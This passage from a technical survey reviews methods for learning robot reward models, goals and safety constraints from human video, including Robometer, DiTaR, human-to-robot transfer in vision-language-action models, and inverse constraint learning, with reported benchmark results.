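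Real failures are more useful than artificial ones, but they are hard to score for progress. For example, a robot may carry a marker to a pen holder and then drop it, losing the progress it had made. It is much easier to judge that a successful attempt was better. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to train a reward model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot, including many failures that nobody had scored.

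The model learns to do three things at once, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{comparison}}.$$

For an expert recording of $T$ frames, the progress target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, and the success target is 1 at the last frame and 0 before it. For a pair of clips, the model estimates which one better carries out the instruction, and its error is

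$$L_{\text{comparison}}=-\log P_\theta(\text{the better clip}\mid\text{both clips},\ell).$$

Giving the better clip a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, while giving it 0.1 costs 2.3. Liang and colleagues build the pairs in several ways:

- They pair a success with a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different progress scores.
- They pair clips of two different tasks and give the instruction for only one. The other clip gets a progress target of 0, so that doing the wrong task well earns nothing.
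- They pair a normal clip with a version in which part of the action runs backwards.

They reduce every clip to eight frames, because otherwise the model could learn to guess from a clip's length. They then tested three versions of the model on recordings from scenes outside the training data:

| Training | Agreement with frame order | Agreement with the ranking of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
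|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The frame-order column measures whether scores rise steadily through a successful video. The ranking column measures whether a model puts failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The last column is the difference between the final scores of successes and failures. Adding comparisons and failures improved the last two measures, which matter most in practice, but hardly changed agreement with frame order. A developer who used only frame order, a common test, would have seen little reason to prefer the better model.

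The improvement carried over to a real robot. In under 45 minutes of practice with Robometer, success at putting a bowl on a table rose from 20% to 85%, while practice with the smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. In a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then the lid on the pot, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70% and RoboReward didn't raise it.

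Robometer still has some of the weakness of temporal distance. In the 150-frame cup delivery, frame 60 has a progress target of 0.40, but if the person pauses there for 30 frames, the target for the frames just before the pause drops to about 0.33. A common version of this problem occurs when recordings continue after the task is done, which Liang and colleagues corrected by checking ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended. They also point out that the model has no access to contact forces and did not learn to recognise unsafe states. They suggest adding a separate safety output, which would need its own labels.

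### Separating the task from the background

A reward can also respond to things unrelated to the task, such as a lamp or a change of camera angle. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiTaR, a model designed to reduce this problem. It learns to split each short clip into two compact codes.

In the first stage of training, a decoder has to reconstruct the later part of a clip from its beginning, the instruction and a small code. Since the instruction already describes the task, training pushes the code to store everything else the decoder needs, such as lighting and camera movement. The researchers then freeze this part of the model, remove the decoder's instruction and train a second code to supply the missing information. Since the frozen code already covers the background, the new one should mostly describe how the task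 changes the scene.

Another network learns to predict the task code from the preceding images and the instruction. If $e_t$ is the prediction error at time $t$, the reward is

$$r_t=e^{-e_t}-e^{-e_{t-4}}.$$

So the robot earns a reward when its behaviour becomes more like the task than it was four steps earlier, but not when its behaviour looks typical without improving. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, for example, the reward is $0.82-0.61=0.21$.

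Separating the codes greatly improved the robots' success rate. Across 12 simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, robots trained with DiTaR's reward averaged 94.3% success, compared with 67.2% for a version with a single code learned without the instruction. ReWiND, an earlier progress model, reached 65.2%, and robots with no learned reward reached 56.8%. A poor progress score can be worse than none, since on four tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, robots trained with ReWiND reached only 55.0%, compared with 74.6% for robots with no learned reward and 87.5% for those trained with DiTaR.

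On a real arm, Li and colleagues used each reward to score the same 150 demonstrations and trained a policy on each set of scores. DiTaR's policy succeeded in 83.3% of 30 trials and ReWiND's in 43.3%.

DiTaR's scores were also steadier when the researchers shifted the camera. In videos of successful real-world attempts, its reward changed by 4.2%, compared with 10% to 61% for three other rewards. In simulation it still changed by 24%, so the separation is far from complete.

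DiTaR solves less of the problem of human video than these numbers suggest. About 95% of its training footage shows real robots, and the rest shows simulated ones. The simulated robots received the benchmark's true success signal alongside the learned reward, which limits how far a false positive could mislead them. The published tests of the reward mostly use expert videos altered by shuffling frames or turning the camera, so they give little evidence about how it would score a failed attempt that looks like a success.

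### False positives that remain

Reward models still often disagree with people about how well a robot did. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models' judgments of real robot attempts with those of people who had watched the same attempts. When the task was picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time. On tasks that involved tools, agreement was only 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

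In one example with an explicit constraint, a robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The robot knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores as the lid approached the table. In another attempt, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spilled some beside it, and two of the models kept increasing the reward. Poor cameras can't be the whole explanation, because people judged these attempts correctly from the same kind of video.

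Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. This is an even bigger problem for human video, since people rarely film themselves failing at household tasks. For one of the models, adding written descriptions of typical failures made little difference, but adding videos of failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the gain was about 10%, and it came only when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failure.

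Robometer also produces false positives. Yang and colleagues compared a successful attempt at folding cloth with a failed one, giving a point each time a model's estimate of progress reached a new high. With Robometer's estimates, the failed attempt scored 88% as much as the successful one. The figure was 82% for VIP and 97% for GVL, which asks a general vision-language model to estimate progress. This was only one pair of attempts, but their robot training results also suggest a problem with Robometer's reward. A two-armed robot learning to hand over an object succeeded in 5 of 30 trials after 90 attempts with Robometer's reward, and in 14 of 30 with a plain success reward.

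Their own model, RARM, gives no reward when its confidence is low. It compares the robot's last few frames with every part of one successful demonstration and finds the best match. The robot gets a point only if the match is strong and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match. On the cloth pair, this reduced the failure's share to 50%. Without the test for a strong match, the failure received almost twice as much reward as the success. After 90 practice attempts, the robot trained with RARM folded clothes successfully in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 for the one trained with Robometer. However, the method requires a representative demonstration and works poorly on repetitive tasks such as stirring, in which the same picture recurs at different stages.

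A rising success rate doesn't prove that a reward is sound. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that when a policy practised opening a drawer with Robometer's reward, its success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object. RoboReward had the same effect, which also appeared on a physical robot.

A reward model can rank outcomes sensibly and still train a robot to make a particular mistake more often. Suppose that 30% of a policy's attempts succeed and score 0.9, 10% move the wrong object and score 0.6, and 60% achieve nothing and score 0.1. The average score is 0.39. Suppose also that one round of practice multiplies the share of each outcome by 1 plus its score minus the average. Successes grow to 45% of attempts, but wrong-object attempts also grow, to 12%, because they score above the average.

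### Checking a reward before optimising it

It is much cheaper to find these errors in stored videos than after a robot has practised on them. Accuracy on stored attempts is a useful start. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.83 with how well robots went on to learn. But an average treats all errors alike, and practice doesn't. The most informative clips come in pairs that differ in one respect:

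| Clips to compare | What a sound reward should do | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt on the wrong object and a fumble that achieves nothing | Score the wrong-object attempt no higher | Practice that spreads a mistake |
| One video with its own instruction and with a different one | Score highly only with its own | Ignoring the instruction |
| The gripper in its final position, with and without the object | Score highly only with the object | Rewarding the arm's position |
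| One attempt from two camera angles or under two lamps | Give nearly the same score | Responding to the background |
| One attempt with and without a 30-frame freeze | Give no extra reward for the freeze | Confusing time with progress |
| A quick finish and a long stall just before the finish | Give the finish a higher total | Paying the robot to stall |
| A cup that goes around the laptop and one that goes over it, both ending on the coaster | Give the detour a higher total | A missing constraint |

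The comparison between a wrong object and a fumble follows from the rule in *CriticHack*, which requires only attempts by the starting policy. These are the right attempts to use because they contain the mistakes this robot makes. Human video is a poor substitute because it contains few failures and none by a gripper. The freeze test also catches real errors. When Li and colleagues duplicated frames in videos of successful attempts, one earlier reward, based on the video's predictability, rose by 5% to 7%.

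For the last two rows, the developer should compare total scores for whole attempts rather than scores for single pictures. Small bonuses at each step can add up to more than a correct score at the end, as happened with the robot that put off finishing its task. The laptop test should also include detours of several lengths, to distinguish a firm limit from a mild penalty.

The way a reward fails suggests how to repair it. *CriticHack* describes a repair, which needs no labels, for rewards that give credit for moving the wrong object. The method redraws the robot's video with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then scores the attempt again. If the instruction was to open a drawer, an opened drawer stays open in the new video, but a nearby box that the robot moved instead returns to its place, so moving it no longer looks like progress. This stopped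 the increase in wrong-object attempts on both tasks tested and on the physical robot. It wouldn't help with the laptop, because the cup is the right object and only its route is wrong. That failure needs a separate constraint, or examples of the forbidden route with low scores.

The number of test clips limits what an error-free result can show. If none of 30 independent wrong-object clips scores too high, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clips with no errors. The robot's behaviour also changes with practice, so the stored clips gradually stop resembling the attempts the reward has to score. A developer can allow for this by pausing training at intervals and having a person watch the newest high-scoring attempts, where any false positives the robot has begun to exploit will be concentrated.

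## Training robots directly on human motion

A developer can also train a robot without a reward. Imitation learning needs only demonstrations, and human video can supply more of them if the developer treats the human hand as another kind of gripper. The developer trains one policy on human and robot data together, without writing down the purpose of the task. Anything the policy learns about the goal is stored only in its parameters.

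### The hand as another gripper

At the company Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a plain version of this idea. They started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model that had already trained on a large and varied collection of robot data, and added human data as follows:

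1. People wore a head camera, and in some versions wrist cameras too, and repeated each task with their hands in view. Three of the tasks got three hours of video each and the fourth got five.
2. Software recovered the camera's movement and the 3D positions of points on the hands. From the palm, middle finger and ring finger, it calculated a position and orientation for each hand, as if the hand were a gripper.
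3. The researchers expressed each movement relative to where the hand was when the movement began.
4. They labelled short stretches of video with text describing what each arm was doing.
5. They fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of this human data and robot data from the most similar task.

The third step does much of the work. If $T_0$ is the hand's position and orientation now and $T_i$ is the same thing $i$ moments later, the action is

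$$a_i=T_0^{-1}T_i.$$

A hand that moves 10 cm forward and turns 30 degrees produces the same $a_i$ wherever it starts, and a gripper can make that movement from its own starting point. Kareer and colleagues did not transfer opening and closing from hand to gripper in this way, because they found it hard to estimate how open a hand was while it held something. The robot learned when to grip from robot data alone.

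The policy learns two predictions, one for the text label of the current subtask and one for the motion:

$$p(\text{subtask}\mid\text{images, command}),\qquad p(\text{motion}\mid\text{images, subtask}).$$

Neither depends on whether the task succeeded. The developers controlled for success by choosing which recordings to use. According to the later, longer version of the paper by Kareer and colleagues, reviewers checked that each demonstrator had followed the prescribed strategy and kept both hands visible, and about 90% of recordings passed. So someone had chosen the task and the way to do it before recording began.

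### What only the people had done

In each of four tests, one element appeared in the human data but not in the robot data:

| Task | Element found only in the human data | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | Objects such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | The sorting rule | 57% | 78% |

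The first two rows show the share of trials in which everything ended up in the right place. The third shows the share of nine items that went into the correct bin, and the last shows sorting accuracy. Each figure comes from 20 to 40 trials. The dresser result could be luck if it comes from only 20 trials, but it's unlikely that all four results are. In a fifth test, sorting tools into a toolbox and latching the lids, human video raised the progress score by 59 percentage points.

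Kareer and colleagues also sorted the failures into reasoning failures, where the robot tried the wrong step or put something in the wrong place, and dexterity failures, where it tried the right step but fumbled. Adding human data cut reasoning failures from 39% to 6% on the spice rack, from 62% to 23% on the dresser and from 39% to 13% on the table. Dexterity failures on the dresser rose from 12% to 26%, probably because the robot chose the right step more often and so had more chances to fumble it. This is good evidence that robots can learn something about what to do, and not only how to move, from a few hours of human video.

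The human data helped about as much as data from a different robot. For the table-clearing task, the researchers collected 400 demonstrations on another model of arm. Both these and the human videos helped, but less than demonstrations on the target robot. On the egg and dresser tasks, human data did nearly as well as data from the target robot.

### Why it took so much robot data

The same human videos did not help models with little robot training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests from six starting points: a vision-language model with no robot training, four models trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and a model trained on the full π0.5 mixture, which includes data from many other robots. Adding human video brought no benefit at 0% and 25% but clear gains at 75% and above, and data from the other robots increased those gains further.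 On the dresser task, human video may even have hurt the models with the least pretraining.

Egg sorting best separates the effects of robot data and human video. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), the company's own account, reports that the policy without human video stopped improving after about 60% of the robot data, while the policy with human video kept improving. The extra robot data made the model better at learning sorting from human video, but didn't teach sorting itself.

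The researchers think this happens because a model trained on enough scenes, tasks and bodies begins to represent a task the same way whichever body performs it. To test this, they averaged the network's internal activity for human and robot images and plotted it in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items close together. Without robot pretraining, the human and robot points formed separate groups. They overlapped as pretraining increased, and the overlap grew along with the robots' performance.

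This is fairly weak support for the explanation. A t-SNE plot can distort distances, and a correlation across a handful of models doesn't establish that the overlap caused the transfer. The amount of robot data also grew along with its diversity, so it's hard to say which mattered. Even a perfect overlap would show only that the model represents a person sorting eggs and a robot sorting eggs similarly, which could be because they share a goal or because both pictures contain eggs and cartons.

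### What egg sorting shows

The robot data included putting eggs into cartons, but not choosing a carton by colour. After training with human video, the robot put most white eggs in the left carton and most brown eggs in the right one. Learning this rule from human video is the closest this work comes to inferring an objective from people.

The robot hadn't learned the rule reliably. Guessing between two cartons is right half the time, so if the robot applied the rule to a share $k$ of the eggs and guessed for the others, its accuracy would be $k+(1-k)/2$. Its 78% accuracy corresponds to $k=0.56$, compared with $k=0.14$ for the 57% it scored without human video. Reasoning failures on this task only fell from 52% to 50%, while dexterity failures fell from 43% to 15%, so much of the improvement in the overall egg score came from handling the eggs better.

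The robot also had text to learn from. The human videos carried text labels for each arm's actions, and a label like "put the brown egg in the right carton" would state half the rule. The robot sorted the eggs without predicting subtasks during the test, so the part of the policy that predicts motion must have learned the rule, but that part had trained alongside the labels. To find out how much came from watching, one could relabel the egg videos with text that never mentions colour or side, such as "place the egg", and train again. The command given to the robot matters for the same reason, since "sort the eggs by colour" reveals more of the rule than "put the eggs away".

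The paper's ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time, covers the spice rack and dresser tasks. In these tasks the robot does predict subtasks, and the researchers gave human data to the subtask predictor only, the motion predictor only, or both. Giving it to both worked best. When only the subtask predictor had human data, it produced sensible text that the arm didn't follow. Told to "pick up the spice bottle", the robot reached for bottles already on the rack's tray, and told to put the necklace in the jewellery box, it sometimes put it in the organiser. When only the motion predictor had human data, the errors were in the subtask text, and the policy kept producing instructions to pick up a bottle the robot had already picked up.

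The subtask text is the system's only written objective, and an evaluator can read it. The necklace case is a reason not to rely on it, because the robot acted wrongly even though the text was correct.

### Twenty thousand hours, half an hour or one clip

The largest gains in dexterity have come from far more video. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, converted each tracked human hand into the 22 joint angles of a robot hand. The rise in task completion with more video came without the smaller set of matched human and robot recordings, so the general footage was responsible for it. They also fitted a formula to the error $L$ in predicting human hand and wrist movements on 2,000 held-out clips:

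$$L=0.024-0.003\ln D.$$

The paper defines $D$ as hours of video, but $L$ would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if $D$ counts thousands of hours. The error is 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling lowers it by another 0.002. Models with lower error also performed better on the robot, so developers can use the error to predict whether more video will help. But the error only measures how well a model predicts movement, and the taxi model showed that predicting routes doesn't establish what the drivers wanted.

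The matched recordings mattered most when robot data was scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations, the full system succeeded 88% of the time at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing bottle caps, while versions lacking either the large human corpus or the matched recordings failed. Shirt folding was only partly new to the system, because the matched recordings included towel folding.

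A robot can also learn a task from half an hour of human video, with no robot data. One recent system describes each demonstration by how the hand and the objects move relative to each other, which removes most of the visible difference between a person and a robot. It averaged 92.5% success on four real tasks, and 75% with 15 minutes of video per task. This result is consistent with the finding that transfer needs diverse robot pretraining, because the system's developers built by hand the common description of people and robots that Kareer and colleagues hoped a large model would learn.

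With *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced the human video needed for a new task to one clip, which the robot uses without further training. HOST first estimates how far the robot has got through the demonstrated task. It then predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next if the robot keeps pace with the video, and works out the actions that would produce those images. They trained it on 193,462 robot recordings, plus 5,847 human videos paired with robot recordings of the same tasks.

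On tasks that needed skills absent from this training data, HOST averaged 62% success with the objects in random positions. The best policies that got a written instruction and no clip averaged 45 percentage points lower, and the best policy fine-tuned on 50 robot demonstrations per task reached 56%. The clip therefore carried information that the instruction didn't. But with only one clip, HOST can't compare recordings to infer which parts of a motion are necessary. If the clip shows a cup taking a detour on its way to a coaster, the detour may or may not be part of the task.

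These systems differ less in how they infer goals than in who supplies the goal:

| System | Human video | What tells the robot which task to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours for four tasks | A command, with subtask labels and similar robot data in training |
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 hours | A written instruction, usually with 20 to 100 robot demonstrations per task |
| Chen and colleagues | One clip per new task | The clip |

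In EgoScale, for example, the instruction for one task is "Roll the T-shirt and put it into the basket." The robot is judged on how well it carries out an objective that a person wrote.

### Altered scenes

Human video helps most when the robot's surroundings change. In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same model on either 5,000 hours of human video or 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both versions on 15 robot tasks. The error in predicting a robot's actions on those tasks was similar, at 0.0067 with human video and 0.0071 with robot data. On 25 other tasks, the error was 0.0204 with human video and 0.0254 with robot data, and adding more robot data didn't help. However, an hour of human video contains more experience than an hour of robot data. In the 100-hour sets, the human video contained about 45,000 separate recordings of movement and the robot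 data about 8,000, because people work faster than teleoperated arms.

On a real robot, the model with human pretraining succeeded in 92.5% of trials with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones, across three tasks that included putting a cup on a coaster. The comparison model's success rates were 40% and 0%. The paper's abstract reads as if the comparison model had been pretrained on robot data, but it was a video generator without that pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on human video works much better than pretraining on neither human nor robot data.

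*Open-HumanWAM* extends the comparison to task completion, using a simulator with 50 two-armed tasks. When backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height all varied, the model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video succeeded in 27.6% of trials, and the model pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data succeeded in 22.4%. With only 100 hours of each kind of data, the robot-data model did slightly better.

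The same paper follows one design from 100 to 50,000 hours of human video:

| Pretraining | Same scene as the robot's training | New backgrounds and table surfaces | Everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human video | 87.9% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 87–89% | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 50,000 hours | 87–89% | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Human video made almost no difference in the familiar scene, where the robot had already learned the tasks from robot demonstrations. The human video enabled it to keep doing them when the room looked different. The result was similar on a real two-armed robot. With a new tablecloth, new lighting or both, that robot succeeded in 1 of 40 trials without pretraining on human video and in 27 of 40 with it.

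The variety of the footage matters as well as its length. The researchers compared 100 hours covering 62 tasks with 100 hours covering 2,288, then built larger narrow and varied sets until both series reached the same 5,000-hour collection. Success rose more steeply in the series that began with 62 tasks. Since both series ended at the same point, that one must have started lower, so 100 hours of varied footage is more useful than 100 hours of narrow footage.

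Hand tracking seems to matter too. When the model learned only to predict future video, its success rate with new backgrounds was 13.0%. Adding hand motion for half of the footage raised it to 34.8%. But other groups have improved results without tracking hands. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports better results on unfamiliar robot tasks from training a model to predict future visual states. In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to learn its own compact code for what changed between frames, and used that code in place of actions. Success on real robots rose from 63.3% to 85.0% as the labelled video grew from 1,000 to 5,000 hours.

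### The case for scale

People who favour this approach see it as a repeat of what happened with language models. Physical Intelligence argues that as foundation models grow, they "soak up diverse data sources in ways that smaller models cannot". On this view, a person is one more body in a collection that already includes many robots, so nobody needs to design a special method for transferring from one to the other. Earlier methods masked out hands or redrew them as grippers, which the company thinks improved transfer but tended to reduce generality. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) page describes transfer to dexterous robots as "fundamentally a scaling phenomenon". In Ma and colleagues' account, human video supplies breadth, and a small amount of robot data fits the result to one machine.

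A version of this argument also applies to goals. Varied scenes make it possible to tell one explanation of a person's behaviour from another, and a million hours of ordinary life contains a lot of variation that nobody had to arrange. Somewhere in it, people carry full cups past laptops, empty cups past laptops and full cups past notebooks. A model trained to predict all of those movements would do better if it learned what people were protecting.

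But everyday video contains only the contrasts that people happen to create. If nearly everyone who avoids a laptop is also keeping to the clear side of the desk, more footage will mostly show the two together. A model can then predict the movement well by favoring the clear side, without learning to avoid the laptop, and large policies are known to learn such shortcuts.

### Success at which goal?

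Success rates don't reveal which goal a robot learned, because several goals can lead to the same success. A new tablecloth makes the scene harder to recognise, but it leaves "put the cup on the coaster" and "put the cup where it usually goes" in agreement. Most of the tests above change how things look and leave the candidate goals tied:

| Test | Two goals that would both pass |
|---|---|
| White and brown eggs with two empty cartons | Put white eggs on the left, or keep each colour together |
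| A desk to tidy under new lighting | Put things where they belong, or where they went in training |
| An unfamiliar cup and coaster | Put the cup on the coaster, or on the nearest flat object |
| One clip, with objects in new positions | Reach the same result, or repeat the same steps |

One small change is usually enough to break a tie. For the eggs, an evaluator could put a brown egg in the left carton before the robot starts. A robot that keeps colours together should then put the other brown eggs in that carton, while a robot that puts white eggs on the left should still do so.

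Open-HumanWAM makes the goal more explicit. It reports that instructions often leave the final arrangement unclear, so a second model, HumanWAM-Goal, also takes a picture of the desired result. With the model's parameters fixed, the robot put a bottle in front of a green block or on top of a purple one, depending on the picture. After further training on particular tasks, the model could also follow pictures that showed human hands. These are demonstrations without success rates, but they are better evidence about goals than a high score on one task, because the goal changed while the scene stayed the same.

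The model is still unreliable on tasks it was not trained on. Adding 45,938 hours of human video to 14,618 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 real tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%. In one of these tasks, putting a cup on a coaster, successes rose from one in ten trials to two.

A picture of the result also doesn't show the route taken to reach it. Imitation has an advantage over many learned rewards here, because a policy that copies people will tend to copy their detours, at least in scenes like those it trained on. But data cleaning can remove some examples of people being careful. Open-HumanWAM's filter discards a stretch of video if the hands are nearly still for more than 30% of it, which could include someone waiting for a full cup to settle. In its coaster trials, success depends on where the cup ends up, regardless of its route.

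## Inferring the constraints a person respected

Copying a detour doesn't give a robot the reason for it, so the robot can't determine which part to keep once the desk changes. *Inverse constraint learning* is meant to infer the constraint that led to the detour. It relies on the principle that people reveal a constraint when they pass up an easier or more rewarding action that was available to them.

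*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents an early method based on this principle. The method starts with safe demonstrations, the quantity the person was minimising and a model of how the person could move. It generates other ways of doing the task that would have made this quantity smaller. A person minimising it would have used one of these alternatives if nothing had ruled it out, so each must break a constraint. The method then looks for a forbidden region that every alternative enters and no demonstration does.

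Suppose the person with the coffee wants the shortest route but takes the 1.4 m detour. Every shorter route to the coaster must then break a limit. The straight route crosses bare desk, then the laptop, then more bare desk, and a limit on any of these stretches would explain why the person avoided it. Chou and colleagues therefore guarantee their result for only part of the forbidden region.

The earlier calculation for the cup used the same kind of evidence but allowed for people sometimes taking a longer path for no reason. The strict version treats every unnecessary centimetre as evidence of a constraint.

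### Alternating between behaviour and constraint

Most of the cheaper paths in a real task are hard to list. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, find the important ones by training a robot to look for them. Their procedure alternates between two problems:

1. Start with a first guess at the constraint, such as one that forbids nothing.
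2. For each task, train a policy to collect as much reward as it can under the current constraint.
3. Compare these policies with the demonstrator, and change the constraint to penalise what the policies do and the demonstrator doesn't.
4. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the constraint that does best on held-out data.

If $C(\pi,c)$ is the total penalty that policy $\pi$ collects under constraint $c$, step 3 looks for the constraint that makes the following sum over the $K$ tasks as large as possible:

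$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[C(\pi_k,c)-C(\pi_k^{E},c)\big].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the trained policy for task $k$ and $\pi_k^{E}$ is the demonstrator's. The full sum also includes policies from earlier rounds, so that a new constraint doesn't allow a shortcut that an earlier one ruled out.

In the coffee example, the first policy goes straight over the laptop. The person never does this, so the constraint begins to penalise the space above the middle of the laptop. The next policy cuts across a corner instead, and the constraint grows to cover the corner. The rounds can stop when no policy finds a penalty-free route better than the person's.

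Kim and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with a hidden speed limit and, separately, a hidden boundary on where it could walk. In both cases the learned limit converged to the true one, although the researchers had made this easier by considering only linear limits on the quantity that was actually constrained. When they added random errors to the demonstrator's actions, the method no longer recovered the exact limit, but the resulting policy was as safe as the demonstrator and earned more reward.

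The procedure requires the reward for each task and a simulator in which to train a new set of policies every round, and footage of somebody's kitchen provides neither. A developer could use a reward learned from video, but errors in that reward would cause errors in the inferred constraint. For instance, if the reward leaves out the person's fondness for walking past the window, the method will infer a constraint that forbids the shorter route they passed up. If the reward already favours the detour, the person's route will look like the best one available and the method will infer no constraint.

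### Why one task is not enough

When the demonstrations cover only one task, the easiest way to separate the demonstrator from the trained policies is to forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. A constraint learned this way from one coffee delivery would rule out the laptop, the bare desk around it and the far side of the room. A robot that obeyed this constraint could deliver coffee along that route and do little else.

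Other tasks show which of these places are harmless. If the person carries the same cup to the printer and passes over the bare desk on the way, the constraint cannot forbid that part of the desk. After enough tasks, the only places still forbidden are those the person avoided even when crossing them would have helped.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze. The simulated robot could walk through the walls, so only the demonstrations showed where they were. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Neither averaging ten separately learned constraints nor taking their highest penalty at each point worked. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls.

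Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more evidence. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible with as many distinct demonstrators' policies as there are combinations of state and action, provided that each policy reaches the limit set by the constraint. A 6-by-6 grid with five possible moves would need 180 policies. They consider exact recovery too demanding a goal, since a robot has to be safe only in places where its tasks give it a reason to go. They also prove a weaker guarantee that, with enough tasks, a robot will on average be nearly as safe as the demonstrator on new tasks of the same kind. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many tasks. Because this guarantee covers only the average, the robot could still fail badly on an unusual task.

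Pooling tasks from several people creates another problem, because their preferences differ. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) try to separate personal preferences from limits that everyone shares. Their program groups unlabelled demonstrations by similar preferences, then marks a place as forbidden only if doing so makes the demonstrations clearly more probable.

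The test used 20 routes across a small grid, half from a simulated walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. Over 50 runs, the program found 95.5% of the forbidden cells on average, and 86.9% of the cells it marked were really forbidden. It wrongly marked some dry cells that neither walker had happened to visit. Assuming one kind of walker instead of two lowered these scores only slightly, to 93.5% and 85.7%. So the work is better evidence that a program can learn different people's preferences than that doing so helps it infer constraints. A developer also has to specify in advance how many kinds of people there are, which is hard for 100,000 hours of video.

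### Keypoint Constraint Learning

A constraint also affects the shape of a single path. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid training policies in every round. Its method, Keypoint Constraint Learning (KCL), starts from images with depth. Existing models outline the objects and track distinctive spots on them, called keypoints, and the depth readings give the keypoints' 3D positions.

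KCL considers two main kinds of limit. If $p$ is a keypoint on the cup, $q$ is the centre of an obstacle and $\theta$ is the cup's tilt from vertical, they are

$$\rho-\lVert p-q\rVert^2\le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma-\cos^2\theta\le 0.$$

The first constraint keeps the cup at least $\sqrt{\rho}$ from the obstacle, and the second limits its tilt. For a 30-degree limit, $\sigma$ is $\cos^2 30^\circ=0.75$. A cup tilted by 20 degrees satisfies the constraint because $\cos^2 20^\circ$ is about 0.88, while one tilted by 40 degrees violates it because $\cos^2 40^\circ$ is about 0.59. KCL has to find $\rho$ and $\sigma$.

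It does this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of most constrained problems. For a cost $J$ and one limit $g\le0$, they include

$$\nabla J+\lambda\nabla g=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda g=0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how strongly the limit restricts movements that would better meet the objective. The last condition means that $\lambda$ can be nonzero only when the person is at the limit, where $g=0$. Engineers then call the limit *active*.

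In the coffee example, we can describe the route by one intermediate point, halfway along and $y$ metres to the side of the straight line, and place the centre of the laptop on that line. KCL's usual cost function is the sum of the squared movements, here $J=2(0.5^2+y^2)$. For a 1.4 m detour, $y$ is about 0.49.

At that point the cost rises by $4y=1.96$ for each extra metre of $y$, so the person could have saved effort by moving closer to the laptop. Suppose the limit is a minimum clearance $r$, so that $g=r-y$. The first condition becomes $1.96-\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=1.96$. Since $\lambda$ isn't zero, the person must have been at the limit, so $r$ must be 0.49 m.

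If a plant stood on the outer side of the detour, 80 cm from the cup, moving closer to it would only have lengthened the route, so its multiplier would be zero. We can infer from the clip that people may come within 80 cm of the plant, but not how much closer they could go.

KCL solves for all the thresholds and multipliers together, choosing the values that bring the demonstrations closest to satisfying the conditions. It then drops any limit that was never active. It also loosens each remaining limit slightly and drops it if the demonstrations are no harder to explain without it.

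In a simulated test, a robot arm carried a cup past an obstacle with a 30-degree bound on tilt. Qiu and colleagues compared KCL with three other methods in 1,000 trials each:

| Method | What guides the robot | Kept the limits inferred from the demonstration | Avoided the real obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCL | Learned distance and tilt limits | 100% | 100% |
| K-VIL | Imitation of how keypoints move | 63.5% | 97.1% |
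| ReKep | Constraints written by a vision-language model | 64.9% | 97.7% |
| MBIRL | A learned cost without firm limits | 0.3% | 2.1% |

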